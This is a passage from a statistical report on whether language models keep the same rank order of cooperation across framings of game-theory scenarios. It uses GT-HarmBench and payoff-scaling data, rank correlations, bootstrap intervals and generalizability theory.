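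Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, applied W to test questions rather than games. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instructions for each task, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left roughly 200 per task, and ranked the models under each paraphrase. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks with 16 models, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks with 11 models. With that many paraphrases, 1/*m* is negligible, so these values are close to average rhos. In one case, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger model's from the same family by 46%.

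They also found that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases with a negative tau. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 200 paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs, and the worst pair will show poor agreement even if the typical pair agrees well. Each paraphrase was also scored on only 100 questions, so some of the disagreement comes from noise, as described earlier.

### Allowing for noise

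A rank says nothing about the size of the gap behind it. Two models at 90% and 89% are as far apart in rank as two neighbours at 90% and 40%, although more answers could easily reverse the order of the first two. A *bootstrap* is a standard way to find out how much this matters:

1. Draw scenarios at random from the original set until the new set is equally large. Some scenarios will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
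2. Recompute every model's rate under both framings from the new set, and then rho.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an interval for rho, and the same procedure gives an interval for each model's rank.

If all the models answered the same scenarios, each draw of scenarios should apply to every model and both framings, so that an unusually tempting scenario affects all the rates together.

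The bootstrap works poorly for models that are nearly tied, as Hall and Miller (2009) prove in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*. If two models have the same true rate, each would come out ahead half the time in repeats of the study. But the bootstrap starts from the observed rates, so if chance has put one model ahead by one standard error of the difference, that model will lead in about 84% of the resamples. More data do not fix this, because the bootstrap still treats whatever gap chance produces as real. Hall and Miller recommend smaller resamples, which make small gaps less likely to decide the order, but the researcher then has to choose the resample size. The problem arises when the true gap is about as small as the sampling error, which is common among models that nearly always cooperate.

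Such an interval also treats the set of models as fixed. To generalize to language models as a whole, a researcher has to treat the models as a sample, and even 14 models is a small sample. With 14 models, an observed rho of 0.85 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.95, and a rho of 0.09 has one from -0.48 to 0.60 (the report's own calculation).

A simpler check is to count the rank reversals that exceed sampling noise. For two models with rates *p* and *q* on *n* scenarios each, the standard error of the gap is at most about √((*p*(1 - *p*) + *q*(1 - *q*)) / *n*) if their errors are independent. A pair counts as a clear reversal if one model leads by more than two standard errors under one framing and trails by more than two under the other. If a pair has a real gap under one framing and an exact tie under the other, chance will produce a clear reversal about 2% of the time. Fourteen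 models form 91 pairs, so one or two clear reversals could be accidents.

### How GT-HarmBench works

GT-HarmBench, the set of high-stakes situations introduced earlier, suits these measures because Cobben and colleagues gave the same models the same games in very different forms and published each model's score. They began with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks from AI. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties whose choices affect one another, matched each to the simple games that fit it (three on average), and wrote a scenario for every match. It then graded its own scenarios for realism and correct structure, and 1,535 of 1,816 passed.

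The set contains 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts. Another 180 are Coordination games, in which the players only need to make the same choice, and 141 are games of Battle of the Sexes, in which they want to match but prefer different options. The last 28 are No Conflict games, in which one option is best for both players whatever the other does. These serve as a sanity check.

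A program confirmed that the payoffs had the right structure in all but five scenarios. Two people sorted 30 of the stories into the six games without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26. GPT-5.1 wrote and graded stories and was then one of the 15 models tested on them, which is not ideal, although it came only ninth in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each scenario consists of two stories of about 300 words, one from each player's point of view. In self-play, a model answers both in separate conversations, with no information about who the other player is. The score is the share of scenarios in which the two answers produce the highest total payoff. In all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, this requires both players to cooperate, so the score is the joint cooperation rate. Counting unreadable answers as failures hardly affects most models, but it lowers the overall score of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B from 43%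 to 33%.

Cobben and colleagues also report how often each pair reached a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. This helps establish whether Gemini 3 Pro (9% joint cooperation) is individually more cooperative than Grok 4.1 Fast (2%), which the joint rates alone don't settle. Both copies of Grok defected in 91% of the stories, so exactly one copy cooperated in at most 7%, and Grok's individual rate cannot be much above 6%. Gemini's is between about 9% and 17% (the report's own calculation). Gemini is therefore more cooperative than Grok, though neither is very cooperative.

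The models saw the games under three framings:

- the story alone, which describes the outcomes in words
- the story with the numerical payoffs added
- the bare payoff matrix, with no story and with the options labelled "Action A" and "Action B"

The main results use one answer per scenario. To measure the variation between runs, Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 of the scenarios. A model's overall score had an average standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points between runs, and 92% of outcomes matched the model's most common outcome for that scenario. They estimate a standard error of 0.7 points for an overall score on the full set. Scores for a single type of game vary more. On 50 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini had a standard deviation of 8 points, which would shrink to about 2.6 on all 490.

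### Stories against bare matrices

The published tables list each model's score under the story and the change when the story is removed. The bare-matrix scores below are the sum of the two. They are this report's own calculations, as are all the correlations and counts of reversals based on them. Each score is the percentage of scenarios with the best joint outcome, and a bare-matrix score may be off by a point because of rounding. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because Google withdrew it before the bare-matrix runs.

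| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: story | bare | Chicken: story | bare | Stag Hunt: story | bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 0 | 92 | 94 | 70 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 8 | 87 | 82 | 84 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 29 | 88 | 92 | 72 | 43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 0 | 71 | 24 | 79 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 | 90 | 92 | 72 | 92 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 0 | 89 | 93 | 39 | 27 |
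| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 | 91 | 94 | 31 | 40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 0 | 66 | 85 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 89 | 93 | 55 | 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 0 | 36 | 25 | 85 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 91 | 93 | 85 | 88 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 0 | 44 | 58 | 38 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 0 | 87 | 85 | 26 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 0 | 54 | 92 | 20 | 37 |

The agreement between the two orderings is very different in the three games.

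| Game | Rho | Tau-b | Reversed pairs (of 91) | Clear reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | 0.85 | 0.71 | 10 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.09 | 0.10 | 40 | 29 |

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the floor

In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the models' scores range from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. With the bare matrix, 12 of the 14 models score zero. This is a *floor effect*, where differences between models disappear because nearly all of them score close to the bottom of the scale. A *ceiling effect* occurs when nearly all of them score close to the top.

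Unreadable answers also count as failures, but the equilibrium scores rule out parser failure as the explanation for the zeros. Both copies defected in at least 99% of the bare games for 11 of the 12 models that scored zero, and in 93% for the twelfth, DeepSeek V3.2. Other studies have also found recent models defecting in one-shot games with little story around them.

The rho of 0.50, which looks like moderate agreement, comes entirely from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The other 12 models all have a bare score of zero, so without these two there is no second ordering and rho is undefined. The 12-way tie also prevents rho from reaching 1. Even if GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had been the top two under the story, in the same order, rho would have been only 0.61. Tau-b is 0.40, but simple tau would be 0.21 because 66 of the 91 pairs are tied.

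The two exceptions carry some information, because they came second and third under the story, and two models picked at random would both land in the top three only 3 times in 91. But both date from 2024 and answer without a separate reasoning stage, unlike most of the others. Perhaps they still cooperate sometimes because they do not work out the best reply to a payoff matrix, which would tell us little about how cooperative they are.

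Claude Opus 4.5, the most cooperative model under the story, is involved in the two clearest reversals. It cooperated more than GPT-4o with the story (98% to 79%) but less without it (0% to 29%). Its order with Llama 3.3 70B also reversed, by smaller margins. The third reversal, between GPT-4o and Llama, only just exceeds the noise, since the two were 5 points apart under the story with a standard error of 2.5.

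For the other models, the question can't be answered because their scores are at the floor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both score zero once the story is removed. They may be equally uncooperative without it, or Claude might still cooperate more if the temptation to defect were smaller, and the payoffs in these matrices are too clear for the difference to show. A study that compares orderings needs framings under which most models score somewhere in the middle. A small pilot with a few models would show whether a framing does this before the researcher pays to test the full set.

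### Chicken and its hidden ceiling

The evidence for a stable order is strongest in Chicken, where rho is 0.85. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B, the lowest-ranked models with the story, remain near the bottom with the bare matrix. Ten pairs swap places, but half of them do so by margins that noise could explain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5.1 by 90% to 89% with the story and behind it by 92% to 93% with the bare matrix.

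Many of the other gaps are just as small. With the bare matrix, eight of the 14 models score between 92% and 94%. The standard error of the gap between two of them is nearly 2 points, so the order within this group means very little.

They bunch there because the scale effectively ends at 94%. In 61% of the Chicken scenarios, the total payoff is highest only when both players give way, and in another 33% that outcome ties with one in which only one player gives way. In the remaining 6%, the total is higher if only one gives way. A model that always gives way therefore scores 94%, the same score that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 get with the bare matrix. To score higher, the two copies would have to make opposite choices in the right scenarios without communicating. A ceiling can therefore be below 100%, and finding it requires checking how the score is calculated.

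The ties also mean that the score is not quite a joint cooperation rate. Under the story, Grok 4.1 Fast gets 54%, but both copies gave way in only 40% of the scenarios. To test whether their scoring affected the overall ranking, Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoff numbers 1,000 times, keeping the order of the payoffs and each model's choices the same. The Chicken scores fell, but the overall ranking had a rho of 0.99 with the original, and no model moved more than two places. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the particular numbers used for scoring. Because the choices stayed fixed, the test does not show how the models would rank if they read a different prompt.

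All five clear reversals in Chicken involve Grok 4.1 Fast or Llama 3.2 3B. Grok rose from 54% to 92% when the story was removed and overtook four models by more than noise: Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. The fifth reversal is between Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 30B. Llama 3.2 3B also raises a separate problem, which is clearest in the Stag Hunt.

### The Stag Hunt and the choice of models

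In the Stag Hunt, the models' order with the story barely predicts their order with the bare matrix. Rho is 0.09, and 40 of the 91 pairs of models swap places. Of these swaps, 29 are clear, though a few only just. Qwen3 8B cooperated more often than Claude Opus 4.5 with the story (85% versus 70%) but less often without it (38% versus 90%).

Llama 3.2 3B fell from 79% to 1%, probably because it answered "Action B" to every bare game rather than because it changed strategy. It also fell from 100% to 0% on the No Conflict games, where one option is best for everyone. In the other bare games, its two copies matched in all of the Coordination games and nearly all of the Battle of the Sexes games, always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and almost always took the safe option in the Stag Hunt. The tables do not list individual answers, so this explanation is inferred from the averages. When Cobben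 and colleagues asked the models to identify which of the six games a scenario represented, Llama 3.2 3B was right 11% of the time, less than the 17% expected from guessing.

There is good reason to leave out a model that ignores the payoffs, because its bare cooperation rate is not worth ranking. Without that model, rho rises to 0.27 in the Stag Hunt and to 0.89 in Chicken, where the only clear reversals left are three that involve Grok.

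Leaving out more models raises the Stag Hunt figure further.

| Models left out | Rho in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.27 |
| Both Llama models | 0.52 |
| Both Llama models and Qwen3 8B | 0.69 |

A researcher could go from reporting no stability to reporting a fairly strong correlation by dropping three of the 14 models. The case for dropping Llama 3.3 70B is much weaker than for the smaller Llama model, because it got 96% of the bare No Conflict games right. Its behaviour in the bare Stag Hunt is still odd. Both copies took the risky cooperative option in 22% of the games and both took the safe one in 31%. In the other 47%, they disagreed or gave an unreadable answer. If each copy had chosen independently and cooperated 46% of the time, those figures would be about 21%, 29% and 50%. The model may have been choosing more or less at random, perhaps influenced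 by how the matrix was laid out for each player.

Many models are inconsistent when the payoffs don't determine the right choice, and excluding those models would select for stability. Qwen3 8B got every No Conflict game right, so the only reason to exclude it would be its effect on the correlation. The defensible correlation is 0.27, from the 13 models that passed a check unrelated to the ranking. With so few models, this is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one.

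Joint scoring does not explain the low correlation. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each copy chose the cooperative option, if every scenario in which the two answers did not match counts as one cooperative choice and one safe one. On that measure, rho for all 14 models is 0.17, compared with 0.09 under joint scoring.

### Adding the payoffs to the story

Going from a story to a bare matrix changes many things at once. The intermediate framing separates some of these changes by keeping the story and adding the numbers. Cobben and colleagues report its effect for 14 models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken combined. It lowered the average rate of best joint outcomes by 10.6 percentage points and raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 points.

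The models varied widely around this average. The scores of the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B fell by 15 to 30 points. Those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose.

Unequal shifts like these can change the order. With the story alone, Gemini 3 Flash led Gemini 3 Pro by about 10 points across the two games combined. This report calculates that if Flash lost at least 15 points and Pro lost almost none, Flash is now behind. In other cases, the shifts widen an existing gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already ahead of every GPT-5 model on the two games combined, and adding the numbers to the story put it further ahead.

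Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated with itself in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. Adding the payoff numbers beside the stories barely changed its behavior, but it never reached joint cooperation when only the numbers were left. Something in the stories themselves apparently gave it a reason to cooperate, rather than a failure to notice the payoffs.

One possible explanation is harm to people outside the game. In the weapons scenario, mutual defection brings a constant risk of misfires by autonomous drones, and in other stories patients, voters or whole economies are at risk. The matrix lists only the two players' points, so a model that cares about bystanders loses a reason to cooperate even though the players' own payoffs are the same. The reasoning that Cobben and colleagues analysed for four models fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, which fell furthest in the Prisoner's Dilemma,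 appealed to total welfare and to AI safety more often than the other three. If those concerns are why it cooperated, removing the story also removed its reason to cooperate, and its fall from 98% to zero need not be inconsistent.

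## Separating shifts that all models share from shifts peculiar to one

When Cobben and colleagues added payoff numbers to their stories, some models' scores fell by 15 to 30 points and others hardly changed. Such a change combines a shift that all the models share with shifts peculiar to each model, and only the peculiar shifts can alter the models' order. We can measure the two separately by writing each cooperation rate as a sum of terms.

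### Adding up the log-odds

Percentages are awkward to add, because no framing can raise a rate of 80% by 30 points. Statisticians therefore often convert a rate into *odds*, the number of cooperative choices per defection, and take the natural logarithm. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 20% has -1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. For one model under one framing,

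log-odds of cooperation = overall level + model term + framing term + model-by-framing term

- The *overall level* is the average over all models and framings.
- The *model term* is how far this model's average over the framings lies above or below the overall level.
- The *framing term* is how far the models' average under this framing lies above or below the overall level.
- The *model-by-framing term* is whatever remains, which is how much this model's response to this framing differs from the average model's response.

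To compare Models A and B under a framing, subtract one sum from the other. The overall level and the framing term appear in both sums, so they cancel:

gap = (A's model term - B's model term) + (A's model-by-framing term - B's model-by-framing term)

If the model-by-framing terms are all zero, the gap between two models is the same under every framing. A framing term of any size therefore cannot change their order. The models swap places only if the difference between their model-by-framing terms is opposite in sign to the difference between their model terms, and larger in magnitude.

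The payoff-scaling study by Han and colleagues provides real data. They multiplied all the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. Their main results cover five models. They reported a sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separately because Google had marked that version as a preview, so other researchers might not be able to test it again. The table compares two of the ten payoff scales. The log-odds in it, and all the variance components, coefficients and correlations below, are this report's calculations from the study's tables.

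| Model | Payoffs × 0.01 | Payoffs × 2 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | +3.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 64% | +0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 44% | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64% | 61% | -0.12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 43% | -0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 71% | -0.44 |

The average change across models is +0.58, which is the change in the framing term. Grok rose by 2.71 more than the average, which is the change in its model-by-framing term. Without Grok, the average change would be only +0.04. Because the framing term is an average, it can be well above zero even when most models barely move, so it counts as a shared shift only if the individual changes are similar.

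### Gaps that shrink and lines that cross

Suppose we draw a line for each model from its rate at the smaller payoffs to its rate at the larger ones. The gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano shrinks from 35 points to 7, but Gemini stays ahead. This is a *non-crossing* interaction, because the order stays the same. Grok's line starts below the other five and ends above them all, which makes it a *crossing* interaction.

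Whether the gap between two models has changed can depend on the units. If a framing multiplied two imaginary models' odds of cooperating by 19, the ratio of their odds would stay the same, but the difference between their cooperation rates could change.

| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% (odds of 4) | 98.7% (odds of 76) |
| Model B | 50% (odds of 1) | 95% (odds of 19) |
| Gap in percentage points | 30 | 3.7 |
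| Gap in log-odds | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A and B respond identically in log-odds, although B seems to respond far more strongly in percentages because it gains 45 points and A gains fewer than 19. Shifts that are equal in percentages can also be unequal in log-odds. The three imaginary models in the first section each lost 30 points, from 80%, 60% and 40%, but their losses in log-odds were 1.39, 1.25 and 1.79.

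Whether two models swap places between framings doesn't depend on using percentages or log-odds, because converting rates to log-odds keeps higher rates above lower ones. The choice does affect the total amount of interaction measured, since a framing that pushes most rates towards 100% will produce plenty of interaction in percentages even if no models swap places. Log-odds reduce this problem, but they are infinite at exactly 0% or 100% and can't recover an order that a floor effect has erased.

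### How generalizability theory measures the two parts

Education researchers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the marker. A strict marker who takes two points off every essay doesn't change the ranking, but a marker who dislikes one pupil's style can. *Generalizability theory* is a set of methods for measuring these influences. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2025) introduces it with an imagined test of writing ability.

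A *G study* (for generalizability) estimates *variance components*, the amounts of variance that come from the people, from each kind of condition, and from their interactions. A *D study* (for decision) then uses these components to predict how reliable a different test would be, such as one with more questions. Brennan points out that this makes the theory useful for designing efficient tests as well as for finding sources of error.

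The *generalizability coefficient* applies to relative comparisons:

generalizability coefficient = variance between people / (variance between people + relative error)

Relative error includes only the interactions between people and conditions, because anything that affects everyone equally cancels out when people are compared. The stricter *index of dependability* applies to absolute levels, so its error term also includes the shared effects of the conditions. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from NCME, a US association of measurement specialists, gives an example in which the variance between people is 0.25. After averaging over the conditions, the interactions with people add up to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, so the generalizability coefficient, which uses relative error, is 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. Shared effects of 0.02 and 0.01 raise the error to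 0.12, so the index of dependability is 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68.

When models replace people and framings replace questions and markers, the first coefficient measures how well a set of framings ranks the models, and the second measures how well it captures each model's own level. The reliability calculated earlier counted only sampling noise as error, but these coefficients also count a model's particular reaction to a particular prompt.

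### Six models, five languages and ten payoff scales

The payoff-scaling data suit this method because every model played in every language at every scale. That gives 6 × 5 × 10 = 300 cooperation rates, each based on 40 games and 800 choices. Han and colleagues published an analysis of variance, which splits the total variation in these rates among its sources. The mean square in the last column is each sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom.

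| Source | Share of variance | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 44.8% | 4.8330 | 5 | 0.9666 |
| Language | 1.2% | 0.1285 | 4 | 0.0321 |
| Payoff scale | 4.3% | 0.4661 | 9 | 0.0518 |
| Model × language | 18.0% | 1.9467 | 20 | 0.0973 |
| Model × scale | 19.1% | 2.0646 | 45 | 0.0459 |
| Language × scale | 3.1% | 0.3331 | 36 | 0.0093 |
| Residual | 9.5% | 1.0219 | 180 | 0.0057 |

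The analysis uses raw cooperation rates rather than log-odds. This makes little difference for most of the 300 rates, because they are far enough from 0% and 100%, but Grok cooperated in all or nearly all of its choices in several game conditions.

The shares describe these particular prompts. To predict what would happen with other languages and scales, we need the variance components. Each mean square also contains variance from the sources below it, which has to be subtracted first. The result is then divided by the number of rates that went into each average:

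1. The residual component is its mean square, 0.0057. It combines chance with any reaction of a model to one particular pairing of language and scale.
2. For model × language, each average covers ten scales: (0.0973 - 0.0057) / 10 = 0.0092.
3. For model × scale, each average covers five languages: (0.0459 - 0.0057) / 5 = 0.0080.
4. For models, each average covers all fifty prompts: (0.9666 - 0.0973 - 0.0459 + 0.0057) / 50 = 0.0166. The residual goes back in because subtracting both interactions removes it twice.

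The square roots of these components are standard deviations of about 13 percentage points for lasting differences between models, about 10 for a model's particular reaction to a language, and about 9 for its particular reaction to a payoff scale.

If a researcher ranks the models with one language and one payoff scale, all the error counts in full:

0.0166 / (0.0166 + 0.0092 + 0.0080 + 0.0057) = 0.42

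This is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' rates under one prompt and their rates under another that differs in both language and scale. Averaging over all fifty prompts divides the errors by 5, 10 and 50:

0.0166 / (0.0166 + 0.0092/5 + 0.0080/10 + 0.0057/50) = 0.86

A single prompt from this set would rank the models poorly, but the average over all fifty prompts ranks them fairly well. Both figures are uncertain because six models are too few to estimate precisely how much models in general differ. Rough 95% intervals that account only for this uncertainty run from 0.17 to 0.83 for one prompt and from 0.64 to 0.98 for all fifty.

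### Why the stricter coefficient is hardly lower

The index of dependability counts the shared effects of language and scale as error, which should lower it. It is 0.41 for one prompt and 0.86 for fifty, almost the same as without those effects. The component for payoff scale is 0.0001 and that for language × scale is 0.0006. The estimate for language is slightly negative, which can happen when the true value is near zero, and researchers usually set such estimates to zero. In total, the error peculiar to individual models is more than 30 times as large as the shared error.

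In these games, changing the framing mostly shifts cooperation rates differently from model to model, with little shift common to all of them. Keeping the same rank order is a weaker standard than keeping the same rates, because a shift shared by all models leaves their order unchanged. With so little shared shift here, though, the weaker standard is hardly easier to meet. Other framings can cause large shared shifts. Removing the stories from GT-HarmBench's Prisoner's Dilemmas, for example, lowered nearly every model's cooperation rate to zero.

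Averaging across models hides some of the change in individual models. Han and colleagues found that the six models' average cooperation rate varied by only 12.5 percentage points over the ten scales, while the individual models' rates varied by 21.9 points on average. Responses to scale were negatively correlated in nine of the 15 pairs of models, so their changes partly cancelled out in the average.

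When a study tests only a few models, a shift that some models don't share can also look universal. In an earlier version of the study, Han and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and all three cooperated more when the payoffs were multiplied by 1 or 10 than by 0.1. In the newer data, four of the six models follow the same pattern, but Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do the opposite, so higher stakes don't make all language models more cooperative.

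### One model behind most of the scale effect

A large interaction can come from many models or mostly from one. Dropping Grok from the data would eliminate 78% of the model × scale sum of squares. Grok's cooperation rate in English rose from 14% at the smallest payoffs to 100% at the largest, a far larger change than any other model's in any language.

Most of the reordering happens at the two smallest scales, where no payoff exceeds 1. If we average over languages and rank the six models at each of the ten scales, the mean rho between the rankings is 0.64. Without the two smallest scales, it rises to 0.85 and the order is fairly stable, with Grok always in the top three and Claude and Qwen3 always in the last two places.

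It is unclear why fractions have this effect. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process fractions differently because fractions are rare in payoff tables and split into different tokens. In a small check with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writing the payoffs with three decimal places instead of two made no detectable difference, so the number of trailing zeros is probably not the reason.

However, the single-prompt ranking would still be unreliable without Grok. The coefficient would rise from 0.42 to between 0.53 and 0.61, depending on how much of the residual is due to Grok. Most of the remaining error comes from language, and several models contribute to it.

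### What changes with the language

The table shows each model's cooperation rate in each language, averaged over the ten payoff scales. The figures may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 62% | 54% | 60% | 70% |
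| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| *Average* | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 57% |

GPT-5.4 Nano is the most cooperative model in English and the second least cooperative in Chinese. Claude is last in English but ahead of GPT and Qwen3 in Chinese. The five orderings are still quite similar, with an average rho of 0.69.

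Han and colleagues caution against attributing these differences to language alone, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts contain a contradictory goal.

The orderings are consistent with that warning. Those in English, French and Vietnamese, whose prompts share the correct goal, correlate with one another at an average rho of 0.85. Those in Arabic and Chinese, whose prompts share the contradictory goal, correlate at 0.77. The average between the two groups is only 0.59. Six models and five languages provide only weak evidence, but some of the shifts attributed to language may be reactions to a badly written instruction. Correcting the two prompts and running them again would show whether they are.

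### The personality lines inside the averages

Every rate so far is also an average over two instructions. Each player's prompt contained either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" in the language of the game. The study ran no games without such a line, so it did not measure the models' default behaviour, and the average is used here as a proxy for it.

That average combines two very different orderings. Under the cooperative line, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite comes first, at about 95%, and Qwen3 last, at 7%. Under the selfish line, Qwen3 is second, at 80%, and Gemini 3.1 is last, at about 29%. The correlation (rho) between the two orderings is -0.49. At all ten scales, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish.

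Han and colleagues suggest that these two models misunderstood whom they were supposed to cooperate with. The prompt is a story about prisoners, so a "cooperative" prisoner might be one who helps the interrogators by betraying the partner. If that is right, the reversal comes from an ambiguous word and is weak evidence of how willing the models are to help the other player. But the reversal still means that the coefficient of 0.86 applies only to a ranking that gives the two instructions equal weight, not to a prompt containing just one of them.

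### A claim that languages keep their order

In an earlier paper from much the same group, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) seem to claim the opposite. They report that the order of the five languages is "remarkably stable" across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, and conclude that the effects of language are stronger than the differences between models.

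Their claim is about the order of languages within each model, while rank-order stability concerns the order of models within each language, so both can hold. If log-odds were the sum of a model term and a language term, the models would have the same order in every language, and the languages would have the same order in every model. A strong enough interaction between model and language can change either order, and the order with smaller initial differences is easier to change.

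In the payoff-scaling data, average cooperation ranges from 42% to 75% across models but only from 57% to 62% across languages. Because the languages differ so little, the interaction between model and language leaves them with no consistent order, while it only partly changes the order of the models. Kendall's W for the six models' rankings of the languages is 0.01, which corresponds to an average rho of -0.19, almost the lowest value possible with six rankings. Both Gemini models cooperate most in Arabic, while GPT and Grok cooperate least in it.

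Huynh and colleagues compared how common four strategies were in each language, rather than comparing cooperation rates. The strategies were always cooperating, always defecting, copying the other player's last move (tit-for-tat), and repeating one's own move after a good result but switching after a bad one (win-stay, lose-shift). To identify them, Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated players, applied it to the models' games, and kept only the games it classified with more than 90% confidence.

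Players with different strategies can cooperate equally often. When two players cooperate for ten rounds, their play fits three of the four strategies equally well, since only a player who always defects would have acted differently. The confidence filter could also discard more games in some languages than in others. And the labels may describe the play badly. In the later payoff-scaling data, where Han and colleagues used a similar classifier without the filter, about 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat didn't fit any of the four strategies exactly.

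The claim of stability is also poorly supported. Huynh and colleagues give no measure of agreement between the models' orderings of the languages, and their account is inconsistent. In the main text they name Arabic as the language with the most unconditional defection, but in the appendix they name English. They also report in the appendix that Vietnamese produced the most unconditional cooperation, but in the main text they group it with Arabic as prone to defection. Elsewhere they report that models with lower penalties in English tended to have higher ones in Vietnamese, which is a crossing interaction. Even a perfectly stable order of languages would not show that language matters more than the choice of model, because an order does not measure the size of the differences.

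The two studies tested different models and measured different things, so both results could be correct. For cooperation rates, however, the payoff-scaling data contradict a common order of languages across models. These data are the better evidence because the design is balanced and the rates are published in full.

### How many framings a reliable ranking needs

The same variance components predict how well other sets of prompts would rank the models. In the first seven rows of the table, each language appears with each scale, while in the last three, no two prompts share a language or a scale.

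| Languages | Scales | Number of prompts | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5, one per language | 5 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 6, one per language | 6 | 0.81 |
| 13 | 13, one per language | 13 | 0.90 |

Adding more prompts of one kind soon stops raising the coefficient. With a single language, it can't exceed 0.64 however many payoff scales the researcher tries, because averaging over payoff scales doesn't remove each model's particular reaction to that language.

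For ranking the models, it is much more efficient to change everything at once. Six prompts that differ in both language and scale are about as good as 20 that cross five languages with four scales, and 13 match the full grid of 100. But such a set can't show whether language or scale caused a change, so a crossed design is better for finding out why the order changes.

These numbers apply if each model plays each prompt 40 times, as in the original data. Fewer games would add noise. Running that many games is affordable with small models. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including pilot and failed runs.

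The number of prompts needed also depends on the models. If their lasting differences were half as large and their reactions to prompts stayed the same, reaching a coefficient of 0.8 would take 23 mixed prompts instead of six. The estimate of six prompts is uncertain even for models like these, since it rises to about 20 if the differences between models are at the low end of their plausible range.

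The estimate of six also applies to new languages and payoff scales similar to those in the study, but not to new action labels or stories, which may affect the models more strongly or more unevenly. A ranking meant to hold across labels and stories needs prompts that vary them too, and a small crossed pilot to estimate how much they add to the error.

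## Whether the ordering survives new labels, stories and instructions

Language and payoff size reordered some of the models in Han and colleagues' games, but labels, stories and instructions change far more of what a model reads. Several experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested these changes. Most of those below measure how far each model's behaviour moves, and none has the order of the models as its main result, so a reader has to work out the order from the published rates. The correlations, standard errors and counts of reversals below are this report's own calculations.

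### "Cooperate" and "Defect", or "Circle" and "Square"

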